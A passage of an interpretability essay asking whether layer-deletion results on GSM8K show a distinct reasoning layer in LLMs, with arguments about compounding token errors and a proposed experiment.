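Deleting layers might reveal a module that repeating them misses, because a layer could be essential to arithmetic yet bring no benefit on a second pass. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) tests for a distinct reasoning layer by removing layers from Qwen3-8B, with and without its thinking mode, and from LLaMA-3.1-8B, then measuring accuracy on GSM8K. Removing middle or deep layers sharply lowered accuracy in both model families, and mathematical reasoning depended more on deep layers than simpler text-continuation tasks did.

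Csordás and colleagues cite a similar contrast from earlier work by Gromov and colleagues, who found that removing half of a model's layers harmed its performance on mathematics but had little effect on MMLU. Together these results are a single dissociation, so mathematics may just be the more fragile task.

The way a model gives its answer could produce much of that fragility. On GSM8K, the model writes out its working, and one wrong token can spoil everything after it. Suppose that deleting a layer adds a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token. A solution of 200 tokens then has a chance of

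0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

of escaping such a mistake, while an answer of one letter has a chance of 99%. The layer would appear essential to mathematics and irrelevant to knowledge questions, even though its deletion did the same damage to every token. This would also reconcile the sharp losses on GSM8K with the finding that late layers mostly refine the current token.

A layer can also be necessary for a task because it is necessary for everything. Deleting the first layer destroys arithmetic, translation and social inference alike, so that layer should not be called an arithmetic module. Conversely, if other layers compensate for a missing one, as Lad and colleagues suggest, a layer that normally does specialised work may look dispensable.

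Task labels also make it hard to identify what a layer does. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes recall from reasoning by how much the model must transform the information it retrieves, and treats the difference as one of degree because most tasks need both. A layer that matters for GSM8K could help the model read the problem or recall how many minutes are in an hour. Calling it a reasoning layer requires evidence that it matters less on problems that need the same reading and recall but fewer steps.

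One experiment could address both the fragility of long answers and the claim that a unit works only as a whole. The experimenter would give the model a correct solution up to the final number and measure the probability it assigns to that number, so earlier mistakes could not accumulate. The experimenter would then repeat the measurement after deleting one layer of a proposed seven-layer unit, then two, and so on up to all seven. If the layers are steps in one recipe, removing any one of them should do nearly as much damage as removing all seven. If they refine a shared estimate, the damage should grow with each deletion. Testing the same deletions on questions of similar length about facts or emotions would show whether the damage is specific to arithmetic.
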